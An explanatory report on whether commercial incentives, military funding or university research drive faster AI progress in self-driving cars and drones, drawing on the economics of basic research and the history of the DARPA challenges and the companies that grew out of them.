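# Commercial incentives, military funding and university research in AI: the evidence from drones and self-driving cars

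## The question and the terms it needs

Self-driving cars and drones have had three kinds of backer: companies that hope to sell the technology, armed forces that hope to use it, and universities that study the underlying problems. Money and people move constantly between these groups, but each wants something different from research. The question is whether the profit to be made from self-driving cars and drones advances artificial intelligence (AI) faster than university research does, and how that would affect the field's openness and the problems it works on.

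The clearest early statement of the case for commerce came from Mary Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House. Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who then ran the Humans and Autonomy Laboratory at Duke University, called military work on autonomy "slow and incremental at best". Commercial drones had overtaken it, she argued, and driverless cars even more so. (That was a verdict on 2017, and later military spending on drones has complicated it.)

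Cummings's explanation was that commercial industries had more money than defence to attract engineers. She compared research and development (R&D) spending in three industries over 2014–16. Carmakers spent about three times as much as aerospace and defence, the industry that builds most military autonomous systems. Aerospace and defence spent only about 15% of what information and communication firms did. Few universities produce graduates in robotics and control engineering, so the richer industries could outbid aerospace and defence for them. In 2015 Uber hired 40 roboticists from a Carnegie Mellon University centre, and in 2016 General Motors paid more than $1 billion for the start-up Cruise Automation. Cummings expected the gap to widen as the best engineers left defence.

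The spending figures are weaker evidence than she took them to be. They are totals for whole industries, and a carmaker's R&D budget also pays for engines and bodywork. Her source was a forecast that combined two surveys of firms, according to the Industrial Research Institute's *IRI Partners with R&D Magazine for 2016 Global Funding Forecast* (2016). The forecast came out in January 2016, so its figures for that year were predictions.

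It also matters whose money is counted. Defense News' *Trump administration could spark small increase to defense companies' R&D spending* (2016) put aerospace and defence companies' own R&D at a steady $21–23 billion a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) put the Pentagon's fiscal 2025 budget for research, development, testing and evaluation at $143.7 billion. The figures cover different years and categories, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. But if the forecast counted only firms' own spending, it left out a great deal of military research.

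Cummings also cited air forces' preference for piloted aircraft, a cause that has little to do with budgets. The developers of the US Navy's X-47 intended it as an autonomous fighter-bomber. It did well in many sea trials, but the Navy then planned to use it as a refuelling tanker. More R&D money would not obviously have changed that decision.

All of this compares companies with armed forces. Universities appear in her paper mainly as a source of engineers, and her figures cannot show whether companies outpace universities. A firm can spend many times more than a defence contractor and still depend on ideas from university laboratories. University teams contributed a good deal to driverless cars, for example.

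"Outpace" also needs taking apart, because it runs together three things:

- **Pace** is how fast capability improves.
- **Openness** is how much of the work outsiders can read and reuse.
- **Direction** is which problems people work on.

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, shows how the answers can differ. It runs robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver on board. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a company post from December, gave its total as "well over 100 million" fully autonomous miles. By August 2026 the total had reached 200 million, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Mileage is only an indirect measure of how well the cars drive, but it would be hard to add tens of millions of miles in under nine months if the system didn't work.

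The December post made Waymo's AI somewhat more open by describing how its parts fit together. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, judged that it revealed "a little more" of the company's secret sauce. An outsider can learn something from such a description but cannot rebuild the system from it. A robotaxi company also has a strong reason to direct its research toward carrying passengers safely through cities, and its mileage doesn't show which other problems in AI were neglected meanwhile.

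### What autonomy involves

Autonomy is a machine's ability to sense, decide and act in the physical world without a person steering it. Cummings used a narrower definition. She called a system automated if it follows fixed if-then rules and always produces the same output for the same input, and autonomous only if it reasons with probabilities and makes a best guess. By her definition, a military drone that takes off, photographs a target and flies home was automated, not autonomous. The broader definition counts more of the systems that armed forces had in 2017 as autonomous than hers did.

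Engineers have traditionally split the work into a chain of modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes this chain for cars. Suppose a car is approaching a cyclist from behind on a street with a van parked ahead.

1. **Sensing.** Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. Software combines the data with a stored map to work out where the car is.
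2. **Modelling the surroundings.** Perception software picks out the cyclist and the van, estimates their positions and speeds, and marks the road surface that is free to drive on.
3. **Predicting.** Other software forecasts where everything will move over the next several seconds. The cyclist will probably swing out to get round the van.
4. **Planning.** The system chooses a path and a speed for the car, in this case by hanging back.
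5. **Control.** The last module converts that path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

The cycle then repeats with new data. Cummings thought the most important factors were how accurately the software models the surroundings and how quickly it updates that model, because every later decision depends on both.

When a car with a modular system does something wrong, engineers can usually trace the fault to one module, which is much harder in a system without such divisions, as *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) points out. But engineers may tune the perception module to score well at detecting objects when that score has little to do with good planning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this problem as the reason for the end-to-end approach, in which engineers train the whole chain together towards the final driving behaviour.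 In the purest version, a single neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from data) turns sensor readings directly into driving commands. It learns by imitating human drivers, or by trial and error with rewards.

Companies disagree about how much to rely on end-to-end systems. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design, while Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. The difference can be exaggerated. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Waymo has also published research on EMMA, a model that goes straight from camera data to planned paths.

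### Why a street is harder than the sky

A drone at altitude needs only a fairly simple model of the world because there are few obstacles at that height. In Cummings's account, the model consists of maps with preferred routes, tall obstacles and no-fly zones, which radar updates during the flight, and the drone navigates to its destination by satellite positioning. A car needs similar maps, but its software must also track every nearby vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, work out where their paths might cross its own, and estimate what each will do next, all in time to brake. Human drivers make these estimates with hardly any effort, so it is easy to underestimate how much computation they take.

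Cummings traced the difference to uncertainty. Keeping an aircraft level takes a feedback loop and good sensors, so it is easy to automate. Working through a checklist after a fire warning takes rules that a computer can also store. Deciding to land an airliner on the Hudson River, as a US Airways captain did in 2009 after losing both engines, takes judgement about a situation that no checklist covers. Driving seems to be mostly a matter of following rules, but it also takes judgement when something unexpected happens, such as somebody stepping out from behind a van.

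Some of her evidence for the limits of machines is out of date. She cited a 2012 result in which an image-recognition program was right 15.8% of the time across some 22,000 categories of object. The argument about uncertainty still holds without this evidence, but it applies to flying in open sky, not to all drones. A small drone flying low between trees or through a building loses most of the advantage of open sky because it has obstacles to avoid.

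### The driving levels

The common vocabulary for cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. It sorts driving features into six levels according to which tasks the driver performs and which the system performs.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | At most warns, or steps in briefly in an emergency | Drives |
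| 1: driver assistance | Handles either steering or speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2: partial automation | Handles both steering and speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3: conditional automation | Does all the driving, under set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4: high automation | Does all the driving under set conditions, and brings the car to a safe stop if something fails | Rides as a passenger, or stays at home |
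| 5: full automation | Does all the driving wherever a typical human driver could | Rides as a passenger, or stays at home |

For the person in the driver's seat, the most important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. Waymo's cars are at level 4, and level 5 remains hard to achieve, as Božović (2026) explains in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*.

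SAE International warns against using the levels to measure the pace of progress. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and no outside test exists that could confirm it. A higher level also does not mean more advanced technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades, even though a level 3 system on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder problem.

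They differ in their operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a feature can work. A claim about progress in self-driving therefore needs to include both the level and the domain. The scheme does not apply to drones because it covers only motor vehicles on roads.

### Basic and applied research

Cummings's R&D totals combine quite different activities. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which statisticians use to count research spending, separates R&D into three types. Basic research seeks new knowledge "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and adds to it, to make or improve a product.

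For self-driving cars, studying why neural networks fail on scenes unlike their training data would be basic research. Finding a better way to predict when pedestrians will cross would be applied research, and getting that method to run fast enough on one company's car would be development. The same team might do all three. The OECD also cautions that the three need not happen in this order. Researchers can return to basic questions after finding a problem in development.

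US defence budgets use similar categories, with basic research coded 6.1 and applied research 6.2. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2022) gives the Pentagon's definitions. Code 6.1 covers research without a specific product as its goal, in fields that bear on long-term national security. Code 6.2 covers research into solutions to broad military needs, but not the development of a particular system. Code 6.3 covers prototypes of components and subsystems for trials.

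According to the Congressional Research Service, these three codes totalled $18.9 billion in fiscal 2025, or 13% of the main defence R&D account. Upgrades to systems already in service or close to full production made up 37%.

Companies also spend most of their R&D money on development. Raymond Wolfe of the US National Science Foundation reports that companies in the United States spent $375 billion on R&D in 2016, of which 7% went to basic research. About 77% went to development. An industry can therefore have a large R&D budget while doing little of the research that universities do.

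The three backers also reward different things. Markets reward a firm for making something that customers will pay for and that rivals cannot quickly copy. Armed forces reward whatever helps them carry out a mission against an opponent. Universities reward new findings that other researchers can read, check and build on. The OECD advises statisticians to expect universities to write up and circulate their results, and businesses to record theirs for their own researchers and protect them by secrecy or other legal means.

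## Why firms, universities and armed forces fund different research

Economists have two main explanations for why companies do so little basic research. One is that a company can rarely capture enough of the value of what it discovers. The other is that scientists want higher pay to work on problems somebody else has chosen, and the extra pay is hard to justify when a product is still far off. Economists developed these ideas mostly with drugs, metals and military aircraft in mind, but the same reasoning leads to fairly definite predictions about self-driving cars and drones.

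### The value a firm cannot capture

Richard Nelson set out the first explanation in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), when he was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute with close ties to the Air Force. A firm will pay for research if it expects to earn more than it spends. This can work well enough for applied research, because the firm knows what it is trying to make and can often patent the result.

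Researchers doing basic research tend to find something other than what they were looking for. Nelson's example was Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of cholera. They recovered, and stayed healthy when he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them. Pasteur stopped his other work to find out why. A poultry company that had paid for that work would have captured very little of its value to medicine.

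Appropriability is the share of an invention's value that its maker can capture. Spillovers are the benefits that reach people who did not pay for the research. Basic research usually has low appropriability and large spillovers, so firms do less of it than would be best for society. *Apresentação* (Albuquerque, 2008), an introduction to a Brazilian reprint of Nelson's paper, highlights the remedy Nelson proposed. He called for deliberate public policy and considered universities the best place for basic research because they have reasons to publish quickly.

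Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, reached much the same conclusion, starting from risk. Nobody can predict the results of research from what goes into it, and a firm cannot sensibly insure itself against failure, because an insured team has less reason to succeed.

It is also hard to collect payment for a discovery. Suppose elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. In principle, everyone who uses the metal for that property should pay the discoverer. So should any inventor whom the result leads to test related metals, and anyone who benefits from what that inventor finds. No workable patent system could keep track of all this. Selling the information privately is awkward too, because buyers cannot judge its worth before seeing it and have no need to pay afterwards.

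Arrow's last reason was that a discovery costs almost nothing to use again. Society gains most if everyone can use it for free, but then nobody profits from producing it. He expected all these problems to affect basic research most, because it is used only as an input to more research.

In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of his original paper, written nearly half a century earlier. But he had come to think it misleading to treat universities as a remedy for market failure, because the shortcomings of markets do not explain why universities are good at basic research.

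Nelson had also assumed that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses, until he studied the history of the transistor. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, so Shockley went back to the underlying physics to understand why. Nelson counted computer science among the fields in which researchers seek both deep understanding and practical solutions. Much research on autonomy has both aims, so it will often be hard to classify a project as basic or applied.

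### Rewards for publishing and rewards for secrecy

Dasgupta and David (1985) gave a better account of why universities behave differently. In *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, they argued that science differs from technology in how urgently researchers disclose their results, not in how abstract the knowledge is or who funds it.

Scientists get credit for being first, and they have to publish to claim it. Technologists earn income from a discovery only while others cannot copy it, so they keep it secret or patent it, which means publishing it in return for a temporary right to exclude others. *Toward a new economics of science* (1994) develops this view and stresses the customs that support openness in universities, such as peer review and rewards for work that other researchers cite.

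On this definition, the same piece of knowledge can be either science or technology. Carraro, Pomè and Siniscalco, in *Science vs. Profit in Research*, apply the definition to the race to sequence the human genome, in which a public project and a private company wanted the same sequence for different purposes. Similarly, a method for predicting where cyclists will go is science if a laboratory rushes to publish it and technology if a robotaxi company keeps it for its own fleet.

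Scientists are rewarded for being first to publish, which gives them a reason to share finished work but hide unfinished work from competitors. *For Money or Glory?*, a study of secrecy in academia, attributes its recent increase to scientific competition as well as to commercial ties.

Nelson and Arrow worried that research would receive too little money. Gans and Murray, in a paper for a 2010 conference, describe a separate "openness gap". Even if private funders pay for an important project, they argue, only public funding and the institutions around it lead to the best level of disclosure. Large corporate budgets for self-driving could therefore solve the funding problem without improving disclosure.

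### Freedom at a university, direction in a firm

Universities would have a role in research even if firms could capture the full value of everything they discovered, because scientists will accept lower pay in exchange for choosing what they work on. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) showed this in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*.

In their model, an idea must pass through several stages to become a product, and it earns nothing unless every stage succeeds. At each stage a scientist can take a practical route, which succeeds with probability p, or another route that may be more interesting but does not bring the product closer. Success at a stage is worth V. Scientists learn which route they prefer only after seeing the idea, and they prefer the practical one with probability a.

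- **A university** pays R, which is what the scientist could earn in another profession, and leaves the choice to the scientist. Its expected payoff is apV − R.
- **A firm** always orders the practical route. Scientists who would rather do something else lose satisfaction worth z, and the chance of that is 1 − a, so the firm has to pay R + (1 − a)z. Its expected payoff is pV − R − (1 − a)z.

A stage is better done in a firm if the extra success from giving orders, worth (1 − a)pV, exceeds the extra pay, (1 − a)z. Since 1 − a appears on both sides, this is true when pV is greater than z.

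In an invented example, p = 0.5, a = 0.6 and z = 5. The firm pays 0.4 × 5 = 2 more than the university. If the value of success, V, is 100, giving orders adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20 to the expected payoff, which justifies the extra 2. If V is only 6, giving orders adds 1.2, so the university is the better place for the research. The firm and the university are equally good when V is 10.

Success in an early stage of research is worth little because the later stages may still fail. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that would be worth $10 billion after ten stages of research. If the last nine stages have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of all succeeding, success in the first is worth about $10 million. At that value, it starts to matter that a company scientist costs $200,000 a year and an academic $100,000.

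The same invented numbers can illustrate a whole line of research. Suppose the product is worth 100 and takes five stages, and R is 0.5, so a university pays 0.5 per stage and a firm pays 2.5. The calculation starts at the last stage and works backwards. Success at any earlier stage is worth what the university or the firm could expect to make from the next stage, whichever is higher.

| Stage | Value of success | Expected payoff in a firm | Expected payoff at a university | Better home |
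|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (last) | 100 | 47.50 | 29.50 | Firm |
| 4 | 47.50 | 21.25 | 13.75 | Firm |
| 3 | 21.25 | 8.13 | 5.88 | Firm |
| 2 | 8.13 | 1.56 | 1.94 | University |
| 1 | 1.94 | −1.53 | 0.08 | University |

No firm would take on the first stage, even though the line of research might lead to a product worth 100. A university could just about justify it. Aghion and colleagues prove that, in their model, it is never optimal for a firm to do an early stage and a university a later one, even if some stages are much harder than others.

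The timing of the handover also matters. A firm could expect to make 1.56 from stage two, so it would be willing to buy the idea after stage one, which is one stage too soon. But if the university expects to sell then, success in stage one is worth 1.56 instead of 1.94. The expected return from stage one falls to 0.47, less than its cost of 0.5, so a funder looking for value for money would not fund it.

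Aghion and colleagues also give an example in which each stage can employ several scientists, who may each succeed independently. An idea that needs eight stages has a 7.8% chance of becoming a product if a firm buys it at the best possible time, but only 4.4% if a firm buys it after the first stage. The chance is lower because the firm hires only about two scientists for the second stage, whereas a university would have employed far more. The example exaggerates the gap by setting academic wages at zero, which lets the university hire without limit.

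For the size of the pay difference, Aghion and colleagues rely on Scott Stern's study of newly qualified biologists with several job offers, which suggests roughly 20–30% of salary. They think this understates the advantage of universities, since some scientists would not join a company at any salary and so never appear in such comparisons. That seems reasonable, but the evidence is about biologists, and pay in robotics could easily follow a different pattern.

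### What a military buyer changes

The model does not include armed forces. A military buyer differs from an ordinary market in at least three ways: it can promise to buy something that does not exist yet, it sets its own requirements, and it often wants secrecy.

A promise to buy makes success more valuable to the firm. In the five-stage example, raising the final payoff from 100 to 200 would make the firm the better place for the research from stage two onwards, instead of from stage three. So military demand should draw companies into research they would otherwise leave to universities.

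Whether the promise speeds up the work depends on the contract. Charles Hitch of RAND described how US practice had changed in a comment printed with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, the Army Air Corps announced roughly what sort of aircraft it wanted, and companies built prototypes at their own expense. Only the winner got a production contract, so the other companies lost the money they had spent. By the time Hitch was writing, developing an aircraft or missile could cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion, and companies competed with drawings instead of prototypes. The government then gave the winner a development contract and paid the costs.

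Arrow saw the value of contracts that guarantee funding, since a government can bear risks that a company cannot. Hitch worried because companies had every reason to be optimistic in their proposals, the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic ones, and competition stopped once it had chosen one. Guaranteed funding can therefore make risky development possible but also remove much of the pressure to finish it quickly.

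Military requirements also affect the direction of research. An army needs drones that can navigate when an enemy jams satellite signals, a much less pressing problem for a parcel delivery company. Nelson ended his 1959 paper worrying that Defense Department policies might be drawing universities away from basic research. Albuquerque supports him with figures for 2007, when the department accounted for half of US federal R&D. It spent 2% of its R&D money on basic research and 89% on development, while the other agencies together spent 47% of theirs on basic research. These figures show the military's priorities, but they can't show that universities would have done more basic research without its money.

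Companies keep secrets to protect their income, and a patent can sometimes protect it instead. Armed forces keep secrets from opponents, and a patent would disclose the invention to them. Not all military-funded research is secret, however, and its openness depends a good deal on who carries it out. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (National Academies, 1982) reports that practically all US universities banned secret work from their campuses after the war and ran what remained mostly at separate sites, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. The Defense Department meanwhile paid for basic research on campus.

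Military demand can encourage firms to do some basic research. In *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, as summarised by AcaWiki, the economist Nathan Rosenberg suggests that where the government is the only buyer, a firm may do basic research to demonstrate its competence.

### Predictions for pace, openness and direction

The theory implies that companies should make faster progress once a product is close and the market looks large, while universities should be more important when the product is many uncertain steps away. If that is right, self-driving cars and drones should have begun mainly in universities or with public money and moved to companies as revenue became more likely. A company's rapid progress after taking over would then be weak evidence about whether it could have managed the earlier stages.

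We should expect research to become less open as it gets closer to a product. Aghion and colleagues assume that academics publish their results unless they sell them, and that firms keep the ideas they buy secret. Arrow was more doubtful that firms could keep secrets, because using information reveals part of it and employees take what they know to their next job. The roboticists who left Carnegie Mellon for Uber presumably took some knowledge with them, though that gave it to one company rather than making it public. Firms also have reasons to publish some of their work, so research close to a product should be less open but not entirely secret.

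The most interesting prediction is that who owns an idea affects which research it leads to. Suppose an idea could lead to an applied project two stages from the market or a more basic one five stages away. The basic project might be worth more than the applied one at academic wages but lose money at company wages. A firm that owned the idea would then put all its scientists on the applied project. If the idea had stayed open to academics, some would probably have worked on each project.

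Aghion and colleagues cite as evidence a study by Steven Kaplan and others of 49 venture-backed firms, mostly in biotechnology and software. Only one changed its core business between its first business plan and three years after going public. This is weak support, as Aghion and colleagues more or less admit. The sample includes only firms that did well enough to go public. A firm can also keep the same business and change its research completely, as Tesla did when it moved to an end-to-end system.

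Real firms and universities are also less extreme than the ones in the model. 3M and Google apparently let some employees spend one day a week on their own projects. Aghion and colleagues explain this by supposing that a manager needs time and effort to learn enough about a project to overrule the scientists. That effort is worth making when a product is close, so company researchers should have more freedom early on and lose it later.

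Universities can use prizes to steer academics towards practical problems. This is cheap if most academics only slightly prefer to work on something else. To win over those with strong objections, a university would generally have to pay at least as much as a firm that ordered its employees to work on those problems.

### Very large firms, scarce researchers and expensive computers

Nelson noticed in 1959 that the companies that paid for basic research tended to have many different products, which gives a company a better chance of finding a use for an unexpected result. Arrow added that a large corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer, though he thought this an imperfect solution. Aghion and colleagues cite a National Science Foundation survey in which private enterprises performed more than 22% of US basic research in 1993–97. Companies can account for that much even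 though they devote only a small share of their R&D to basic research, because their total R&D is so large.

But size can also discourage invention. Arrow compared a monopolist with an outside inventor who licenses an invention to a competitive industry. If the monopolist already makes a profit of 60 and would make 100 with the invention, it gains only 40, whereas the outsider could earn up to 100. By this reasoning, Google had more to gain from its self-driving project than a taxi monopoly would have had, because it had no taxi business to protect when it started.

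The model also makes the handover from university to firm look easier than it is. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019), in *The changing structure of American innovation*, describe three decades in which US universities increasingly specialised in research and large corporations in development. They find that companies often cannot readily turn what universities produce into new goods and services, so an idea can be ready for the handover in the model's terms and still fail to become a product.

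Aghion and colleagues also make the simplifying assumption that the supply of scientists is unlimited, so a firm can hire as many as it likes without taking any from a university. This matters a great deal for robotics because, as Cummings pointed out, robotics engineers are scarce. A firm that hires them for the last stage of one product may also be removing the people who would have started the next line of research.

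Salaries are the only cost in the model, but much AI research also needs expensive computers. If a university and a firm pay the same for computing, the choice between the two does not change, though the early stages become harder to fund. In the five-stage example, the university's expected gain from stage one was only 0.08, so a computing bill of 0.1 would stop the project.

The problem is worse if the firm already owns the machines for its other products and the university has to rent them. The university's advantage in wages then shrinks and may disappear, in which case early research could begin in companies after all. Arrow thought individual talent mattered more to invention than the firm did, and he suggested renting equipment to researchers so that funders could give contracts to individuals. Researchers can now rent computers by the hour, but they still need a big enough grant.

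## How university teams became the self-driving industry

Self-driving cars began in universities and with public money, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that research moves to companies once revenue is near. That is more doubtful here, because Google took up the research in 2009, when nobody was close to selling a driverless ride.

### Early vehicles in Munich and Pittsburgh

By the 1980s, computers that fit in a van could process images fast enough to steer by them. Ernst Dickmanns built some of the first vehicles that steered this way at the German armed forces' university in Munich. Chris Urmson, in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, credits him with early versions of a camera system that, like the human eye, has sharp vision in one small area and coarser vision around it. European governments and carmakers later helped pay for his work through Prometheus, a joint research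 programme.

*ALVINN*, a paper by Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, described a small neural network that took in images from a camera and a laser range finder and produced a steering direction. Pomerleau trained it on simulated pictures of roads. Whenever the network chose the wrong direction, the training program adjusted its connections slightly to reduce the error. The trained network could follow real roads under some conditions, and a later version learned on board a converted Chevrolet van. ALVINN was an end-to-end system, a type that Tesla adopted decades later.

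The US Navy's research office, the National Science Foundation and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for ambitious research on behalf of the Pentagon, all helped to fund ALVINN. The technical report, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989), carries a stamp approving it for unlimited public release, so military funding did not make this research secret.

Research on road driving faded after a successful demonstration of automated highways in 1997. The technology worked reasonably well, according to Urmson, but research funding shifted to military vehicles. For several years, carmakers made only cautious use of this promising public research, slowly turning parts of it into driver assistance.

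### The three DARPA contests

Congress had set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, and DARPA decided to pursue this goal by holding a race. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) explains that only a few research groups were working on off-road driving, and that they concentrated on fundamental understanding. Their prototypes often moved very slowly because the researchers assumed that faster computers would eventually speed them up. DARPA wanted complete vehicles that could average 15–20 mph, so the contest changed what researchers worked on as well as how quickly the research advanced.

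The first race offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle crossed 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest, provided it finished in under ten hours. Nobody could ride in the vehicle or steer it by remote control. Teams could not use federal money, or government equipment that was unavailable to their rivals. This pushed the universities towards corporate sponsors.

Fifteen vehicles qualified in 2004, and two withdrew before the start. Four more got no further than the starting area, including one from a high school, which hit a wall. Another flipped over at its first right-angled turn. A truck called TerraMax repeatedly misidentified bushes as obstacles and backed away from them. Nobody won the prize money. Carnegie Mellon's converted Hummer, Sandstorm, went furthest, but it ran off a mountain bend after 7.32 miles by the usual figure, or 7.4 according to DARPA's own report.

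DARPA doubled the prize and tried again in October 2005, over 132 miles. Two hours before the start, it gave the teams the route as a computer file containing 2,935 points, the width of the permitted corridor and the speed limits. The vehicles therefore did not have to choose a route. Sebastian Thrun led the Stanford team, whose car was called Stanley. His paper *Stanley* explains that the race mainly tested whether the vehicles could find the road and avoid obstacles at high speed.

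Five vehicles finished. Stanley won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of Sandstorm, and another Carnegie Mellon vehicle came third. Gray Team, a small team from Louisiana, came fourth. By 2008 it was selling autonomous vehicles for about $365,000, according to Make:'s *Cars Without Drivers* (2008). TerraMax, which belonged to the truck manufacturer Oshkosh, finished the next day, outside the time limit. Universities took the top three places, but other organisations could evidently complete the course too.

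DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006) put the agency's costs at $7.8 million, plus the single $2 million prize. Divided among the 195 applicants, the prize works out at about $10,000 each, so the money can hardly have been the main attraction for most teams.

The third contest, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, added traffic. Vehicles had to drive about 60 miles around a disused air base in California, obeying the state's driving rules and sharing the roads with the other robots and 30 cars driven by professionals. Teams received a map two days beforehand but learned which checkpoints to visit only five minutes before setting off. Six of the 11 finalists finished. During the contest, the Cornell and Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) cars bumped into each other.

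Carnegie Mellon won with a Chevrolet Tahoe called Boss. DARPA's page from the time has Stanford's car, Junior, crossing the line a minute before Boss, but its current page has Boss finishing 19 minutes before Junior. The finishing order did not decide the winner, because the cars had started one by one and the judges also counted driving infractions.

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 60 miles of streets with traffic |
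| Prizes | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Finalists | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Winner | None | Stanford | Carnegie Mellon |

### How the winning cars worked

Stanley carried five laser scanners on its roof to measure the shape of the ground ahead. Their range was only 30–40 metres, according to *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21* (Buntz, 2025). At 40 mph, the highest speed on the 2005 course, a car covers that distance in about two seconds. A camera had a much longer range, but a picture does not directly show whether a patch of desert is road, sand or rock.

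Stanford's solution was to use the lasers to train the camera software while the car was driving:

1. The lasers found nearby ground that was flat enough to drive on.
2. The software located the same ground in the camera image and learned what colours it had.
3. It then searched for similar colours further ahead, beyond the range of the lasers.
4. If the road looked clear a long way ahead, the car could speed up. If not, it slowed down to a speed at which the lasers alone gave enough warning.

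Nobody had to label pictures of desert roads by hand, and the software could adapt when the road changed colour. Urmson, who was on the rival Carnegie Mellon team, says this allowed Stanley to drive faster than it could have with lasers alone. Stanley also used a learned model of "bumpiness" to slow down on rough ground. Unlike ALVINN, Stanley had separate modules for perception and control, some of which used machine learning.

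Several of the other successful teams relied more on preparation. They combined DARPA's rough map with public sources such as aerial photographs to give their vehicles some information about the terrain in advance. DARPA thought all the vehicles in the 2005 final were mechanically capable of finishing and that the race had largely been a contest between software systems.

In the Urban Challenge, the cars' software also had to interpret what other drivers were doing. Boss's software planned at three levels: it chose a route, decided how to handle situations such as junctions, and then worked out an exact path. Detailed maps helped with all of this. They showed where the lanes went, and therefore where another car would probably go next, so the software could focus on the directions that mattered.

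A new sensor gave the cars a much fuller picture of their surroundings. It had 64 lasers on a spinning head and took more than a million distance measurements a second. Its inventor, David Hall, had entered the 2005 race with Team DAD, which completed only 26 miles. The sensor grew out of that entry, and by 2007 Hall's company, Velodyne, was selling it for $75,000, according to Buntz.

The contests also made research more open. In 2005, DARPA required every team to submit a technical paper and published all the papers, so competitors could read how Stanley worked.

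The winning teams had commercial partners from the beginning, although the universities contributed most of the software. Stanford's paper, which DARPA attached to its report, describes a team of about 50 that included company employees. Volkswagen researchers led the group responsible for the vehicle, and staff of a venture capital firm handled publicity and fundraising. General Motors was the lead sponsor of Boss.

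### From the contests to Google

Larry Page, Google's co-founder, flew in to watch the 2007 race. In 2009 he asked Thrun to assemble a team for the project that later became Waymo. According to New Equipment Digest (2017), Thrun's first hires were all veterans of the Urban Challenge: Mike Montemerlo, Chris Urmson, Anthony Levandowski, Dirk Haehnel and Dmitri Dolgov.

Google kept using many of the same methods. Its cars used detailed maps, lidar, cameras and radar, with machine learning to predict what other road users would do. Within about five years, they had driven more than 700,000 miles autonomously on public roads. Carmakers mostly stayed with driver assistance, which was technically easier.

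Google moved much earlier than the model of Aghion and colleagues seems to suggest. Urmson was giving reporters demonstration rides in 2010, and in 2017 he admitted, "we're still working on it." But the model also predicts an earlier handover when success would be very valuable, as a car that could replace paid drivers everywhere would be. Google could also pay for a long project out of its other profits, while General Motors, which had close ties to Boss, filed for bankruptcy in 2009.

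People then left Google and the universities to start companies of their own. Shift Magazine's *Self-Driving DNA* (2019) traced a family tree of them, which included these:

| Company | Founder or co-founder | Role in the contests |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Chris Urmson | Helped to lead Carnegie Mellon's teams |
| Argo AI | Bryan Salesky | Led the software work on Boss |
| Nuro | Dave Ferguson | Led the planning team for Boss |
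| Zoox | Jesse Levinson | Developed algorithms for Junior |
| Cruise | Kyle Vogt | Worked on an MIT student vehicle for 2004 |
| May Mobility | Edwin Olson | Worked on MIT's 2007 car as a doctoral student |
| Optimus Ride | Sertac Karaman and Albert Huang | Worked on MIT's 2007 car |

The magazine was looking for companies with a link to the contests, so its list shows how widely the experience spread but not what share of the industry had such a link. General Motors, which had sponsored the winning car in 2007, later bought Cruise, whose co-founder had entered the first race as a student.

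### Uber and Carnegie Mellon

Google had recruited a few leading people from several teams, but Uber hired a large part of one laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC). NREC specialised in turning robotics research into working machines for outside clients. NREC's *Urban Challenge* recounts that it built Boss with General Motors.

In February 2015 Uber and Carnegie Mellon announced a research partnership. Within months Uber had hired the roughly 40 roboticists Cummings mentioned, from a staff of a little over 100, for its own laboratory in Pittsburgh. That September Uber gave the university $5.5 million for a professorship and fellowships.

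Uber began offering rides in its test cars in Pittsburgh in 2016, with safety drivers at the wheel. It also bought a start-up that Levandowski had founded after leaving Google, and the purchase led to a lawsuit over trade secrets. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber never launched a driverless service of its own, and in December 2020 it agreed to hand its self-driving business to Aurora, Urmson's company.

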